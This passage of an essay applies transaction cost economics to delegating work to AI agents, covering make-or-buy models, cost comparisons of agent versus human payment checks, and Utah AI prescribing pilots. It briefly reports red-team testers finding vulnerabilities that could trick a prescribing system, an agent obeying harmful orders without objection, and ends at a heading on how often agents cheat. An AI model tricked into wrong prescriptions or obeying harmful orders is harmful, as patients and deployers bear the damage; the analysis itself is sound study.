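With only 100 cases, the agreement target is a rough filter. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier use. If the true rate is 96% and physicians judge one decision per patient, the system has about a one-in-five chance of getting fewer than 95 agreements in the first 100. A system with a true rate of 90% has a 6% chance of passing. Five hundred cases give a much clearer answer. If physicians agree with the system in 95% of them, the true rate is probably between 93% and 97%.

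How well the third stage works depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review a random 100. A mistake that affects 2% of prescriptions has an 87% chance of appearing in the first month's sample, but one that affects a single prescription in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance. The more common mistake would affect about 20 patients in a month and about five in a week, so weekly reviews would limit the harm even if physicians read the same number of cases. Reviewing every reported side effect helps with harms that patients notice, but it may miss someone whose rash was never acne and who stops using the cream.

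Such a record describes the system that produced it. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla, requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal and safety protocol. This requirement protects the value of the early reviews to the extent that the protocol covers changes to the model.

Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure of whether a decision was right, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. This sample is larger than Nolla's, but it averages only six or seven patients per drug, which is too few to say much about most of the drugs.

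In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*. Under a 95% target like Nolla's, the same decisions would have failed before the second review and passed after it. The physicians considered only 69% of the system's referrals to a doctor appropriate. The unnecessary referrals came from deliberate caution, which protects patients but reduces the saving per task.

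About three months into that pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Ordinary use could have continued for years without revealing these weaknesses, because few patients try to trick the system into a wrong prescription.

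## Comparing the total costs of delegation and direct control

The four predictors can conflict. For example, a daily task may depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, and a task with incomplete instructions may produce a result that is easy to check. A deployer therefore has to add up the costs. Tadelis and Williamson do this for the original make-or-buy decision with a small formal model, in which a buyer compares the total cost of using an independent supplier with that of putting both stages under one owner.

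### A model of the make-or-buy decision

The buyer needs a component that costs b to produce if the supplier makes no effort to economize. Each unit of effort, e, lowers this cost by g. Effort is the time and attention that the supplier's managers give to finding cheaper methods, and it costs the supplier y(e). Tadelis and Williamson assume that effort saves more when the supplier controls its own production, because managers who take orders from a coordinator cannot act on all their ideas. Thus gₘ > gₕ, where m stands for market and h for hierarchy.

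The buyer pays a fixed sum and reimburses part of the production cost, and the supplier bears the remaining share, z. A fixed-price contract has z = 1 and a cost-plus contract has z = 0. A higher z leads the supplier to make more effort.

The buyer pays to adapt the work only if two things happen. Circumstances have to depart from the contract, which has probability p, and it must be impossible to find another supplier for the changed work, which has probability s. The model uses p as its measure of contractual incompleteness and s as its measure of asset specificity. If adapting costs K(z), its expected cost is the product p·s·K(z), and the total cost is:

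T = [b − g·e] + y(e) + p·s·K(z)

Part of K is work the supplier has to redo. The rest is waste from bargaining, which Tadelis and Williamson illustrate with lawyers. Suppose two firms have 10 to divide and a court would give each 5. If only one firm hires a lawyer, it gets 7.5, but if both do, each gets 5 again. If a lawyer costs 2, each firm does better by hiring one, whatever the other does. Both firms therefore hire lawyers and end up with 3 each, and the lawyers get the other 4.

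The model then rests on four assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting costs less under hierarchy | Kₕ(z) < Kₘ(z) | A coordinator can order a change, while an independent supplier can hold out for better terms |
| Adapting costs more when the supplier has stronger incentives | dK/dz > 0 | A supplier that bears more of its own costs has more to gain from haggling |
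| Weaker incentives reduce the cost of adapting by more under hierarchy | dKₕ/dz > dKₘ/dz | Stages under one owner behave less like rivals |
| Control over production and control over adaptation go together | gₘ comes only with Kₘ, and gₕ only with Kₕ | A firm cannot leave a supplier alone and step in only when this is useful |

Tadelis and Williamson concede that they have no deeper model to justify the assumption about weaker incentives under hierarchy, though they find it reasonable.

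Let Tₘ and Tₕ be the lowest total cost of each arrangement when the parties choose the best value of z, which we can call z*. The main proposition is:

∂(Tₘ − Tₕ)/∂(p·s) > 0 and ∂z*/∂(p·s) ≤ 0

Hierarchy becomes more attractive relative to the market as the contract becomes less complete or the supplier harder to replace, because p·s multiplies the cost of adapting. That cost is higher in the market, so the market's total cost rises faster. The best incentives also become weaker as p·s rises.

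Tadelis and Williamson give a numerical example. Effort costs the supplier e²/2, and each unit saves 2 in the market and 1 under hierarchy. Adapting costs 2 + 4z in the market and 1 + 4z under hierarchy. (The two costs rise equally fast with z, so the example does not meet the assumption about weaker incentives, but the proposition still holds in it.) Suppose also that b is 10 and that the contract fails to cover what happens 80% of the time. Raising specificity then has this effect:

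| Probability that the supplier is irreplaceable | Supplier's best cost share in the market | Total cost in the market | Total cost under hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 9.12 | 10.18 |
| 50% | 60% | 10.08 | 10.40 |
| 75% | 40% | 10.88 | 10.60 |
| 100% | 20% | 11.52 | 10.80 |

At 50%, the independent supplier's effort saves 1.68 net of its own cost, and adapting costs 1.36 more than under hierarchy, so the market is cheaper by 0.32. At 75%, the saving falls to 1.28 and the extra cost of adapting rises to 1.56, so hierarchy is cheaper by 0.28. The cheaper option changes from the market to hierarchy at 62.5%.

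If the contract failed only 40% of the time, the market would be cheaper even with an irreplaceable supplier. Specificity and incompleteness each add more to the cost of using the market when the other is high, which is the pattern Masten found in aerospace components.

### Why a large firm cannot simply copy a small one

The assumption that both kinds of control go together rules out an obvious improvement, which economists call selective intervention. The supplier would run routine production, where its effort saves the most, and the buyer would take over whenever the work had to change. If this worked, one company would eventually own everything.

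Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, rejects several earlier explanations of why this does not happen, including one of his own. In 1967 he had argued that large firms suffer because messages are distorted as they move up and down the hierarchy, citing an experiment in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing and an owl became a recognizable cat. But messages need not travel to the top if headquarters leaves routine decisions to the people who made them before the merger.

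His later explanation concerns promises. A buyer that acquires a supplier might keep the former owner as manager and promise him the division's profits so that he will go on cutting costs. But the buyer now controls the accounts, so it can reduce those profits by crediting his division less for each part or charging it more for depreciation. He can no longer threaten to take his machines elsewhere, because the buyer owns them, and it can reassign him if he objects.

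The manager in turn promises to look after the machines. But he has already received the money for them, and he can raise this year's profit by running them hard and leaving the maintenance to his successor. The buyer will find the neglect hard to prove.

The buyer must also promise to intervene only when the combined firm will gain, and to reveal those gains and share them as agreed. It can break both promises by misreporting what happened. None of the four promises is self-enforcing, and an outsider would need nearly perfect information to enforce them.

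Firms usually respond by putting the manager on a salary. He then has less reason to wear out the machines or worry about the accounts, but also less reason to economize. He is less interested in new ideas too, because if his division develops a cheaper process, the buying division will ask for credit and probably get it, whereas an independent supplier could refuse to share.

This argument is strongest for a supplier whose owner runs it. Many firms already have salaried managers, so a merger takes away less. Williamson thinks such mergers still have costs, for example because promotion may come to depend more on internal politics, but he calls these costs more speculative and probably weaker.

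In *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?* (2006), the economist Nicolai Foss observes that most of these problems arise because promises inside a firm are hard to enforce, not because of intervention itself. He adds that promises between firms are also hard to enforce where courts work badly, so in some countries promises may be more reliable within firms than between them.

In *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025) describe a different cost of hierarchy, which is that an owner can misuse authority. In their model, a supplier can use a machine for a regular project that benefits the supplier or for one tailored to the buyer. An independent supplier prefers the regular project, so the supplier and buyer have to negotiate whenever the tailored one is worth more. If the buyer owns the machine and employs the supplier, the buyer insists on the tailored project,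 and they have to negotiate whenever the regular one is worth more.

Suppose the regular project is worth 10, the tailored one is worth either 18 or 4, and haggling wastes a quarter of what the parties stand to gain. Using an independent supplier causes a loss of 2 when the tailored project is worth 18, and ownership causes a loss of 1.5 when it is worth 4. With only one supplier, ownership is better if the chance that the tailored project is worth 18 exceeds about 43%.

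Frequent intervention may also do less harm than Williamson's argument suggests. In *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss reports a study that he and three colleagues did at a large European financial services company. They surveyed 528 subunits in 13 countries at two points in time. Subunits were better at carrying out headquarters' strategies where staff across a function saw headquarters intervene often. Foss and his colleagues suggest that people regard regular intervention as guidance and find rare intervention harder to interpret. The evidence is a correlation between survey answers at one company, but it counts against assuming that employees always lose motivation when a superior intervenes.

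### Replacing the supplier with an AI agent

Tadelis and Williamson do not apply their model to AI agents, so each of the following changes is an inference.

Effort is the first thing to change. An agent does not work harder because it keeps a share of the savings, and a deployer that wants more effort can pay for more computation. The terms z and y(e) therefore disappear, and so does the market's advantage in production. (The company that supplies the agent does respond to money, which is a separate problem.)

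Without effort or incentives, the total cost in the numerical example is 10 + 2·p·s at arm's length and 10 + p·s under direction. Direction therefore has the lower total cost for every task that might need changing, as the subordinate mapping predicts. The difference could come from late discovery, because a deployer that looks only at the finished work learns of a problem after the agent has built on it. It can no longer come from an agent haggling over its pay.

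But the model assigns no cost to the coordinator, and human supervision of an agent does have a cost. If supervision costs 0.3 per task, checking only the result is cheaper when p·s is below 0.3, and supervised delegation is cheaper when it is above. This is again a trade-off between market and hierarchy, but the reason not to direct everything is now the cost of human attention rather than the supplier's incentives. The same agent can work under either arrangement. Similarly, when many large companies outsourced their IT services in the early 2000s, employees did the work both before and after (Tadelis and Williamson 2011, *Theories of Firm and Market Organization*).

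Some of the four promises also seem unnecessary. An agent keeps no profit, so the deployer does not have to promise it the net receipts or a share of the gains. The deployer also does not have to promise restraint if the agent works equally well whether or not it expects interruptions, but this is uncertain because it depends on what the agent learned in training. The agent saves nothing by neglecting the deployer's systems, but it can still damage them by mistake. The deployer needs to find such mistakes, which a promise of due care would not help it do.

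Selective intervention therefore looks more feasible with an agent than with an acquired supplier. A company can let an agent handle ordinary invoices, take over an unusual one and hand the work back without renegotiating anything, but it still has to recognize the unusual invoice. Williamson also warns that managers of every kind overestimate their ability to manage complexity, and this remains true when software replaces the supplier.

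An agent may also be too obedient. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, whether from a person or another agent. It may therefore carry out a deployer's harmful order without objecting, whereas the manager of an acquired division would probably complain about an order that was going to ruin a batch of parts.

### An inequality for agent against person

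In the original model, the parties always notice when the work has to change, and the buyer gets the full value of the component once it has paid for the adaptation. An agent's error may go unnoticed. The expected cost of adapting therefore splits into the cost of correcting the errors that someone finds and the loss from those that nobody finds. For a single task, an agent is cheaper than a person if:

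a + k + q[d·r + (1 − d)·L] < h + u·L

On the left, a is the cost of running the agent and k is the cost of checking its work. The agent makes an error with probability q, and the check finds a share d of the errors. Correcting a detected error costs r, and an undetected error costs L. On the right, h is the cost of having a person do the task with the usual review, and u is the probability that an error remains. Preparation costs, spread over all repetitions of the task, would be extra. L includes only losses the deployer bears.

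The right side includes human errors because Williamson insists on comparing feasible arrangements with each other. An agent that makes mistakes may still be better than a person who makes more of them, but a perfect record in a demonstration does not establish that an agent is better than a person who makes mistakes. Williamson also counts the cost of switching arrangements, which favors whatever the organization already does.

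The bookkeeper's job of comparing a supplier's statement with the company's records is an easy case. The figures here, like those for the payments below, are illustrative. For each statement, the agent costs $1 to run and $8 to check. It makes an error in 5% of statements, and checking catches 80% of these errors. Each correction costs $25, which averages $1 per statement. An error remains in 1% of statements, and if each costs the company $200, the average loss is $2 per statement. This brings the agent's total to $12. The bookkeeper costs $20 and also leaves an error in 1% of statements, for a total of $22, so using the agent saves $10 per statement.

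Suppose a supplier writes to say it has a new bank account when the company is about to send it a large payment. A careful employee spends $100 worth of time reading the contract and calling people at the supplier, and still approves a wrong account once in 5,000 cases. The agent costs $2 and is wrong in 1% of cases. A quick check costs $10 and finds 90% of the agent's errors, while a thorough check costs $160 and finds 99%. The thorough check costs more than the employee's work because the checker has to make the same calls and also read what the agent did. Correcting an error costs $100 if someone finds it. If nobody does, the company loses the whole payment.

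| Payment | Agent with quick check | Agent with thorough check | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $63 | $168 | $110 |
| $500,000 | $513 | $213 | $200 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,013 | $263 | $300 |

The agent with a quick check is cheapest for payments up to about $109,000. Between that amount and about $630,000, the employee is cheapest, because the quick check lets through five times as many errors as she does. Above that range, the agent with a thorough check is cheapest, because it leaves half as many errors as she does.

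For payments this large, the company would probably have a second employee check the first one's work. If the check costs another $100 and catches nine out of ten errors, the expected cost of handling a $1,000,000 payment falls to $220, which again makes employees cheaper than the AI agent. A fair comparison has to include the best available check for both the employees and the agent.

The result also depends heavily on the agent's error rate. If the agent were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, handling a $500,000 payment with the quick check would cost $62, compared with $200 for the employee. But a company that makes fifty of these payments a year would need about sixty years without an error to confirm such a low rate.

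### When monitoring makes a person cheaper

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that expensive monitoring can make a person the cheaper choice for critical work. The $500,000 payment is consistent with this, because the quick check leaves too many errors and the thorough one costs more than having a person do the work.

High stakes alone do not make people cheaper than agents, though. A larger L raises the cost of every error that gets through, whoever made it, so it favors whichever arrangement lets fewer through. People are cheaper only if reducing an agent's errors to a person's level costs more than the agent saves by doing the work. This is plausible for a payment that someone has to confirm by telephone, but much less so for a formal proof that safety software is correct, because a computer can check every step for almost nothing, even though a mistake could be disastrous.

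Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of tasks that affect how someone should delegate them. They do not express these as costs, but most correspond to a term in the inequality:

| Characteristics | Where they enter |
|---|---|
| Cost, resource requirements and duration | a, and for long tasks also k |
| Complexity and uncertainty | q |
| Contextuality (how much background the task requires, and how sensitive it is) | q if the agent lacks the background, L if it leaks the information |
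| Verifiability and subjectivity | k and d |
| Criticality | L |
| Reversibility | r and L |
| Constraints (operational, ethical or legal limits) | No single term, since a law may forbid delegation at any price |

Reversibility can change which option costs less, even when everything else stays the same. If the bank could recover 80% of a misdirected $500,000, the loss would be $100,000. The agent with a quick check would then cost $113, less than the employee's $120.

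Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework in which agents that have not yet earned much trust face limits, such as a cap on the value of transactions, while those with a good reputation work with little intervention. The inequality can be used to set such a cap. In the payment example, the cap would be about $109,000 with an agent error rate of 1%, and about $292,000 with a rate of 0.5%.

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation overhead as the total cost of deciding how to delegate, negotiating, writing the contract and verifying the result. This overhead can exceed the value of a short, predictable task with little at stake, so they suggest skipping the procedure for such tasks and just carrying them out. For example, a bookkeeper can forward an invoice in less time than she would need to instruct an agent and check its work.

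They also propose dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. For the $500,000 payment, the agent could collect the contract, earlier invoices and the telephone number on file, and the employee could call that number and decide whether to pay. If this halves her time, the total falls from $200 to $152, made up of $2 for the agent, $50 for her work and $100 for the errors that remain. But she now depends on the agent's file. If wrong telephone numbers in the file raise the rate of undetected errors from 0.02% to 0.03%, the total is $202, which is $2 more than without dividing the work.

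## How well the predictors explain what firms outsource

Researchers can seldom observe the costs in these formulas, because a firm has no record of what a rejected arrangement would have cost. They usually test the theory indirectly, by checking whether firms are more likely to keep work in-house when it is specific, uncertain, frequent or hard to measure. Economists and management researchers have published hundreds of such tests since the early 1980s, and several reviews pool the results.

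### The pooled results

The simplest way to pool studies is to count how many results support the theory. Lafontaine and Slade list results, mostly from economics journals, and mark those that are statistically significant. *A Systematic Assessment of the Empirical Support for Transaction Cost Economics* (David and Han, 2004) counted 308 tests from 63 articles. Of these, 47% supported the theory, 43% found no significant effect and 10% found a significant effect that contradicted it.

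A count doesn't measure how large an effect is. A meta-analysis estimates the size by averaging results across studies, giving more weight to larger samples. *Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006) combines results from 200 articles, and *Organizing Around Transaction Costs* (Crook, Combs and colleagues, 2013) combines results from 143 studies. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A positive number below means firms do more of the work in-house or under closer control.

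| Predictor | Lafontaine and Slade: significant results in the predicted direction | David and Han: tests that support the theory | Geyskens and colleagues: correlation | Crook and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset specificity | about 70% of 25 | 60% of 107 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Uncertainty, all kinds | 4 of 6 | 24% of 87 | – | – |
| Uncertainty about demand | – | – | 0.04 | 0.02 |
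| Uncertainty about technology | – | – | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Measurement difficulty | 4 of 4 | 57% of 14 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Frequency | – | 69% of 13 | – | 0.14 |

These correlations are small. Suppose a firm does half of its work in-house, and we divide all its work into a more specific and a less specific half. With a correlation of 0.12, the firm would keep 56% of the more specific half and 44% of the other. If we instead divide the work by how hard it is to measure, the correlation of 0.24 that Crook and colleagues found means the firm would keep 62% of the harder half and 38% of the easier half. The four predictors that Geyskens and colleagues combined in one model account for only about 6% of the variation in firms' choices.

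A small effect is compatible with a 60% success rate for specificity. If the true correlation is 0.12, a study needs about 270 observations for an even chance of detecting it, and many smaller studies will miss it. If specificity had no effect, only two or three tests in a hundred would significantly favor the theory by chance.

The reviews include some of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, at least three of them include Anderson and Schmittlein's study of sales forces.

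### Results for each predictor

Uncertainty has the weakest record of the predictors. In David and Han's count, 16% of the tests of uncertainty significantly contradicted the prediction, more than chance would explain. One reason is that researchers measured uncertainty in 23 ways, and some kinds of uncertainty give a firm a reason to stay flexible. If a technology is changing fast, a firm that buys from outside can switch to a supplier with a better one. Only three of 18 tests on volatile technology found that it led to closer control. Geyskens and colleagues had expected volatile technology to favor buying from outside, and their results supported this.

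Uncertain demand also seems to discourage ownership. Crook and colleagues found that it was correlated with hybrid arrangements such as alliances (0.22, from only three studies) but not with hierarchy (−0.05). This fits real options theory, which holds that firms delay hard-to-reverse investments when the future is uncertain. In Lafontaine and Slade's tables, manufacturers made more of their own inputs when conditions were uncertain, but all five significant results in retailing showed companies leaving more of the riskier outlets to independent owners.

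Only seven of the 63 articles in David and Han's review tested uncertainty in combination with specificity, as Williamson's prediction requires. Thirteen of their 30 tests supported it. Geyskens and colleagues found a significant combined effect in 10 of 21 studies. Because that was fewer than half, they concluded that the evidence did not support a combined effect. That standard seems too strict. If the predictors never reinforced each other, about one study in twenty would report a significant effect by chance, so ten such results would take about 200 attempts. Researchers probably left some failed attempts unpublished, but hardly that many. The combination therefore probably matters, as it did for Masten's aerospace components, though the pooled data do not show how much.

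Measurement difficulty, which both meta-analyses call behavioral uncertainty, has the largest effect in the later one. That estimate is based on 38 studies, about twice as many as the earlier estimate of 0.13. The later estimate may combine two opposing effects, because the measures cover both results that are hard to judge and work that is hidden. The two-signal model predicts that these affect outsourcing in opposite directions.

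In a more recent review, *Transaction Cost Theory*, Cuypers, Hennart and colleagues (2021) also give measurement difficulty more weight. They report that early research concentrated on asset specificity, which matters most when a firm decides whether to make its own inputs. Measurement difficulty became prominent in research on international expansion, where companies mainly transfer knowledge and have less at stake in specialized equipment. Most work that organizations give to AI agents is closer to the second case.

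Researchers have tested frequency least. Geyskens and colleagues left it out because they found too few studies, while Crook and colleagues had 27. The correlation of 0.14 may arise because setup costs are spread over more transactions. Crook and colleagues add that managers may also want more authority over frequent transactions because these are likely to be important.

### Whether firms that follow the theory perform better

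The theory is also meant as advice, so firms that match their arrangements to their transactions should do better than firms that don't. Crook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.13 between matching and performance, but it comes from only five studies. David and Han found no tests of whether hierarchy outperforms the market when both specificity and uncertainty are high. They mention a study of trucking firms in which matching had no effect on survival.

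Comparing the performance of different arrangements is misleading because firms choose the arrangement to suit the task. Suppose easy components cost 90 to buy and 100 to make, while difficult ones cost 130 to buy and 120 to make. A firm that follows the theory buys the easy ones and makes the difficult ones. Outsourcing the difficult ones too would add 10 to the cost of each. But a researcher who sees only that components cost an average of 120 in-house and 90 outside may conclude that outsourcing everything would save 30 on each component the firm now makes.

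Geyskens and colleagues tried to deal with this by estimating the firm's choice and its performance together. They found that hierarchy was associated with slightly better performance (a standardized effect of 0.10). However, their performance equation includes only whether a firm used hierarchy, not whether hierarchy suited the transaction, which is what the theory is about. Close cooperation between independent firms had a much larger effect, 0.44. But researchers usually measure such cooperation by asking managers, and a manager who is pleased with a partner may rate both the cooperation and the results highly.

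Competition may also hide the benefits of matching. If badly organized firms go out of business, the ones left to study will mostly be well organized, and the differences between them will be small. Crook and colleagues suggest this as a reason the effect of matching is modest. David and Han make the related criticism that most studies of specificity examine large firms that have survived.

Laws that force firms to change their arrangements provide better evidence, because the firms did not choose the change. Lafontaine and Slade list five studies of rules that separate gasoline refiners or brewers from their retail outlets. Four found that separation raised prices or costs, and one found no difference. These results suggest that the original arrangements had advantages, but not necessarily the ones in Williamson's theory. When a refiner and a gas station are separate companies with some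 market power, each adds its own markup, which alone can raise the price.

Firms also seem to correct some of their mistakes. *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances* (2000) found that firms tended to change how they governed an alliance when the original structure did not fit the transaction. Cuypers and colleagues conclude that, on average, firms make the choices the theory recommends, but that researchers have no systematic explanation for the firms that don't.

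### Opinions and indirect measures

Public data rarely show how specific or complex a component is, so most of the studies that Lafontaine and Slade review rely on interviews or questionnaires. As in the research on sales forces, the answers may reflect the decision itself. A manager may think of a part as special because the company already makes it.

Cuypers and colleagues point out further problems. Some surveys measure how much a firm has invested in a relationship but not how much of the investment's value it would lose elsewhere. Other studies use spending on research or advertising as a measure, sometimes only as an industry average, although such spending may produce skills that are useful to many partners. Most studies also measure only one side's investments, even though both sides have to accept the arrangement.

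The same measure can represent several predictors. Lafontaine and Slade list the engineering effort in Monteverde and Teece's study of car components under both human specificity and complexity. Their tables also list the frequency of fashion changes in the shoe trade under risk, the importance of the retailer's effort and specific human skills. David and Han found 27 measures of specificity, and the choice of measure affected the results. Tests based on specialized skills supported the theory 75% of the time, compared with 53% for specialized production equipment.

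Defenders of the theory can reply that careless measurement usually hides a relationship, because random errors in managers' ratings make correlations smaller. Both meta-analyses correct for this, but the correction does not help if the errors favor the theory, as they would with the manager who thinks her part is special. However, Geyskens and colleagues examined ten differences in study design, including whether studies gathered their own data or used existing records, and found no systematic pattern.

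Journals may also prefer studies that confirm a theory. Lafontaine and Slade suspect some such bias because the published results agree so well. Geyskens and colleagues estimated statistically that two unfavorable results were missing for specificity, and adding these back left the correlation at 0.16.

### The property-rights alternative

Grossman and Hart's property-rights theory starts from the same facts as Williamson's, specific investments and incomplete contracts, but can predict the opposite. In their theory, owning an asset gives a party more reason to invest, because it has something to fall back on if negotiations fail. A manufacturer that buys its supplier therefore has more reason to invest, while the supplier has less. Who should own the asset depends on whose investment matters more.

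Lafontaine and Slade set out a model of this kind, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose each unit the supplier invests adds 20 to the joint gain and each unit the manufacturer invests adds 10. Investing i units costs i²/2. If the deal fails, whoever owns the supplier's plant still gets 4 from each unit of its own investment, and the other side gets nothing. The two split the gains from a deal equally, so each invests up to the average of what a unit is worth with a deal and without one:

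| | Supplier invests | Manufacturer invests | Joint gain after investment costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 12 | 5 | 205.5 |
| Manufacturer owns the plant | 10 | 7 | 195.5 |

Separate ownership is better by 10 because it protects the more productive investment. If we swap the 20 and the 10, common ownership is better by 10. In Williamson's theory, by contrast, the case for common ownership is stronger the more value the parties would lose by separating, whichever side's investment creates that value.

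Two studies in Lafontaine and Slade's review favor the property-rights prediction. In British manufacturing, companies were more likely to integrate when the buyer's industry did a lot of research, but less likely when the supplier's industry did. Mexican shoe manufacturers were less likely to own their retailers when fashions changed often. A retailer then needs to know customers' tastes well, and an employed shop manager has less reason to learn them than an independent owner. Where the two theories disagree, however, studies of manufacturers and their suppliers mostly support Williamson. Property-rights theory does better in retailing and franchising. Few researchers have tested property-rights theory directly.

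The shoe retailers are one of several cases in which firms make specific investments but stay separate. Crook and colleagues cite research in which carmakers and suppliers that relied on trust and shareholdings in one another made more specific investments than more integrated rivals and performed better. In David and Han's count, specificity predicted closer coordination between independent buyers and sellers in 19 of 24 tests, but predicted ownership in only 26 of 45. Firms with specific investments seem to want more than a simple market contract, but they often don't buy their partner.

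### Capabilities as an explanation

A firm may also keep work in-house because it does the work well. According to resource-based theory, some assets are more valuable inside a particular firm because they fit its routines and employees. A firm would then keep them even if every supplier were honest and every contract complete.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because an asset that gives a firm an advantage is usually also specific to it. But a specific asset doesn't always give an advantage. A welding robot built for one task in a factory gives the factory no advantage if competitors can easily buy similar robots. Crook and colleagues used this difference to compare studies. The correlation with closer control was 0.19 where assets were specific and also rare or hard to copy, and 0.10 where they were only specific. They also cite a study of restaurant chains in which building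 such advantages affected managers' decisions more than the risk of exploitation did.

The remaining 0.10 suggests that capabilities do not explain everything, and Crook and colleagues think the two motives reinforce each other. Geyskens and colleagues point out that both theories often predict the same choice, so they propose measuring managers' motives directly. Until more researchers do this, a correlation between specificity and in-house work is only partly evidence about transaction costs.

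### How far the record supports a forecast about AI agents

Pooled correlations can help describe a large number of tasks together, but they are little help in predicting whether a firm will outsource any one of them. For example, if a firm does half of its work in-house, someone using measurement difficulty alone to guess whether a task is outsourced would be right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

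The effects also vary between settings. For specificity, Geyskens and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.16 and a standard deviation across settings of 0.16. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, they are zero or negative in about one setting in six. For measurement difficulty, the same calculation gives about one in five. If AI agents were another setting of this kind, each prediction would have roughly an 80% chance of being in the right direction. That is probably too optimistic, because all of these settings involved people and companies. In 2021, Cuypers and colleagues still listed the effect of AI on governance as a subject for future research.

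The forecast for measurement difficulty deserves more confidence than the one for specificity. Specificity matters partly because firms fear hold-up, which an agent that keeps no profit has little reason to attempt. But a deployer that cannot tell good work from bad has the same problem whether a person or an agent did the work. There is little evidence for a general forecast that uncertain tasks will stay with people, since the results for human suppliers depend so much on the kind of uncertainty.

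If deployers behave like the firms that stopped short of buying their partners, they may respond to a difficult task by supervising the agent more closely instead of giving the task back to a person. A study that records only whether an agent or a person does the work would miss this.

Organizations' current choices about what to delegate to agents are also weaker evidence of what works than established firms' choices about what to outsource. Competition has had decades to drive out manufacturers that bought components they should have made. Most organizations that use agents have done so for a few years at most, and the models keep changing, so some of their choices will turn out to be mistakes.

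Differences in how well agents do each task also make the theory hard to test. If organizations give agents more programming than strategic planning, the reason may be that programs are easier to check or that agents are better at programming. A fair test would be whether, among tasks that agents do equally well, people keep more of the ones whose results are hard to measure.

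## Opportunism: the AI agent and the company that supplies it

The studies of outsourcing all concern people and companies that can profit from breaking a promise. Williamson made such opportunism one of the theory's two assumptions about behavior. An AI agent keeps no earnings, so it may not fit the assumption. The company that supplies the agent does fit, because it earns more when its customers pay more.

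### What the assumption does in the theory

In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile" and acknowledged that the definition was controversial. Guile includes lying, hiding a fact, and misleading a partner without saying anything false. A self-interested supplier without guile bargains for the highest price it can get and then does what it promised.

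In *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, Peter Klein (2006) addresses the objection that economists already assume self-interest and need nothing more. He answers that where opportunism is possible, nobody can count on a partner to keep its promises without safeguards.

Suppose the carmaker and the workshop from the door-panel example never deceive each other. They still cannot foresee every event, so their contract has gaps. But they can add a general clause, in which each promises to disclose what it knows when something unexpected happens and to accept any change that benefits the two together. If both keep that promise, the workshop can safely buy its stamping tool. Williamson's 1985 book used this kind of reasoning to show what would be enough if one of the theory's conditions were missing:

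| Limited foresight | Opportunism | Specific assets | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | A complete plan at the start |
| Yes | No | Yes | A promise |
| Yes | Yes | No | Competition between suppliers |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Safeguards or common ownership |

Without opportunism, the prediction about asset specificity fails, because neither side uses the other's dependence to reopen the price. The prediction about uncertainty partly holds, because even when the haggling stops, someone still has to notice that circumstances have changed and work out what to do. Measurement remains a problem, since an honest supplier can report bad work only if it notices it. The prediction about frequency depends mainly on setup costs, which have little to do with honesty. Williamson's case against selective intervention would also fail, because it assumes that people will break promises nobody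 can enforce.

### Whether firms would exist anyway

Several critics accept that people sometimes cheat but doubt that this explains why firms exist. In 1996, Kathleen Conner and C. K. Prahalad asked what would happen if everyone were honest. Two honest people still know different things, and neither can pass on everything they know. An employee who follows a manager's directions uses the manager's knowledge without learning it. An independent supplier acts on its own judgment, so the buyer has to explain and persuade whenever the two disagree. Giving directions saves effort when the manager knows better, but it makes the work worse when the employee knows better.

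Hodgson (2004) argues in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* that contracts also fail for reasons other than opportunism, such as an honest misunderstanding of what a clause requires. A company that blames opportunism for such a failure may choose the wrong remedy. Hodgson does not reject the theory or deny that opportunism occurs.

Sumantra Ghoshal and Peter Moran made a harsher criticism in 1996. They argued that the theory is bad for practice because honest employees infer from controls designed for cheats that their managers distrust them. The employees then cooperate less willingly, and the managers see this as a reason for more control.

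Williamson replied the same year that partners who are candid about the danger can protect themselves against it, for example by making commitments they can't break without loss. A manager who thinks ahead will also count resentment among the drawbacks of a control. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson used Herbert Simon's milder phrase "frailty of motive" for everyday lapses, which he considered harmless. But he argued that managers mostly deal with exceptions, and that opportunism matters when a serious disturbance falls outside the contract.

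This answers the complaint that the theory is unfair to people, because even rare opportunism can justify a safeguard when the stakes are high. It is a weaker answer to Conner and Prahalad. Two honest firms could agree that one will follow the other's directions, but such an agreement is close to what Coase meant by employment, and it shows that direction is useful even among honest people.

Conner and Prahalad's argument is the easiest to apply to AI agents. A deployer that knows something the agent does not benefits from telling it what to do, even if the agent would never cheat. Whether the deployer also needs protection against the agent depends on how agents behave when they could easily cheat without a check detecting it.

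### How often agents cheat

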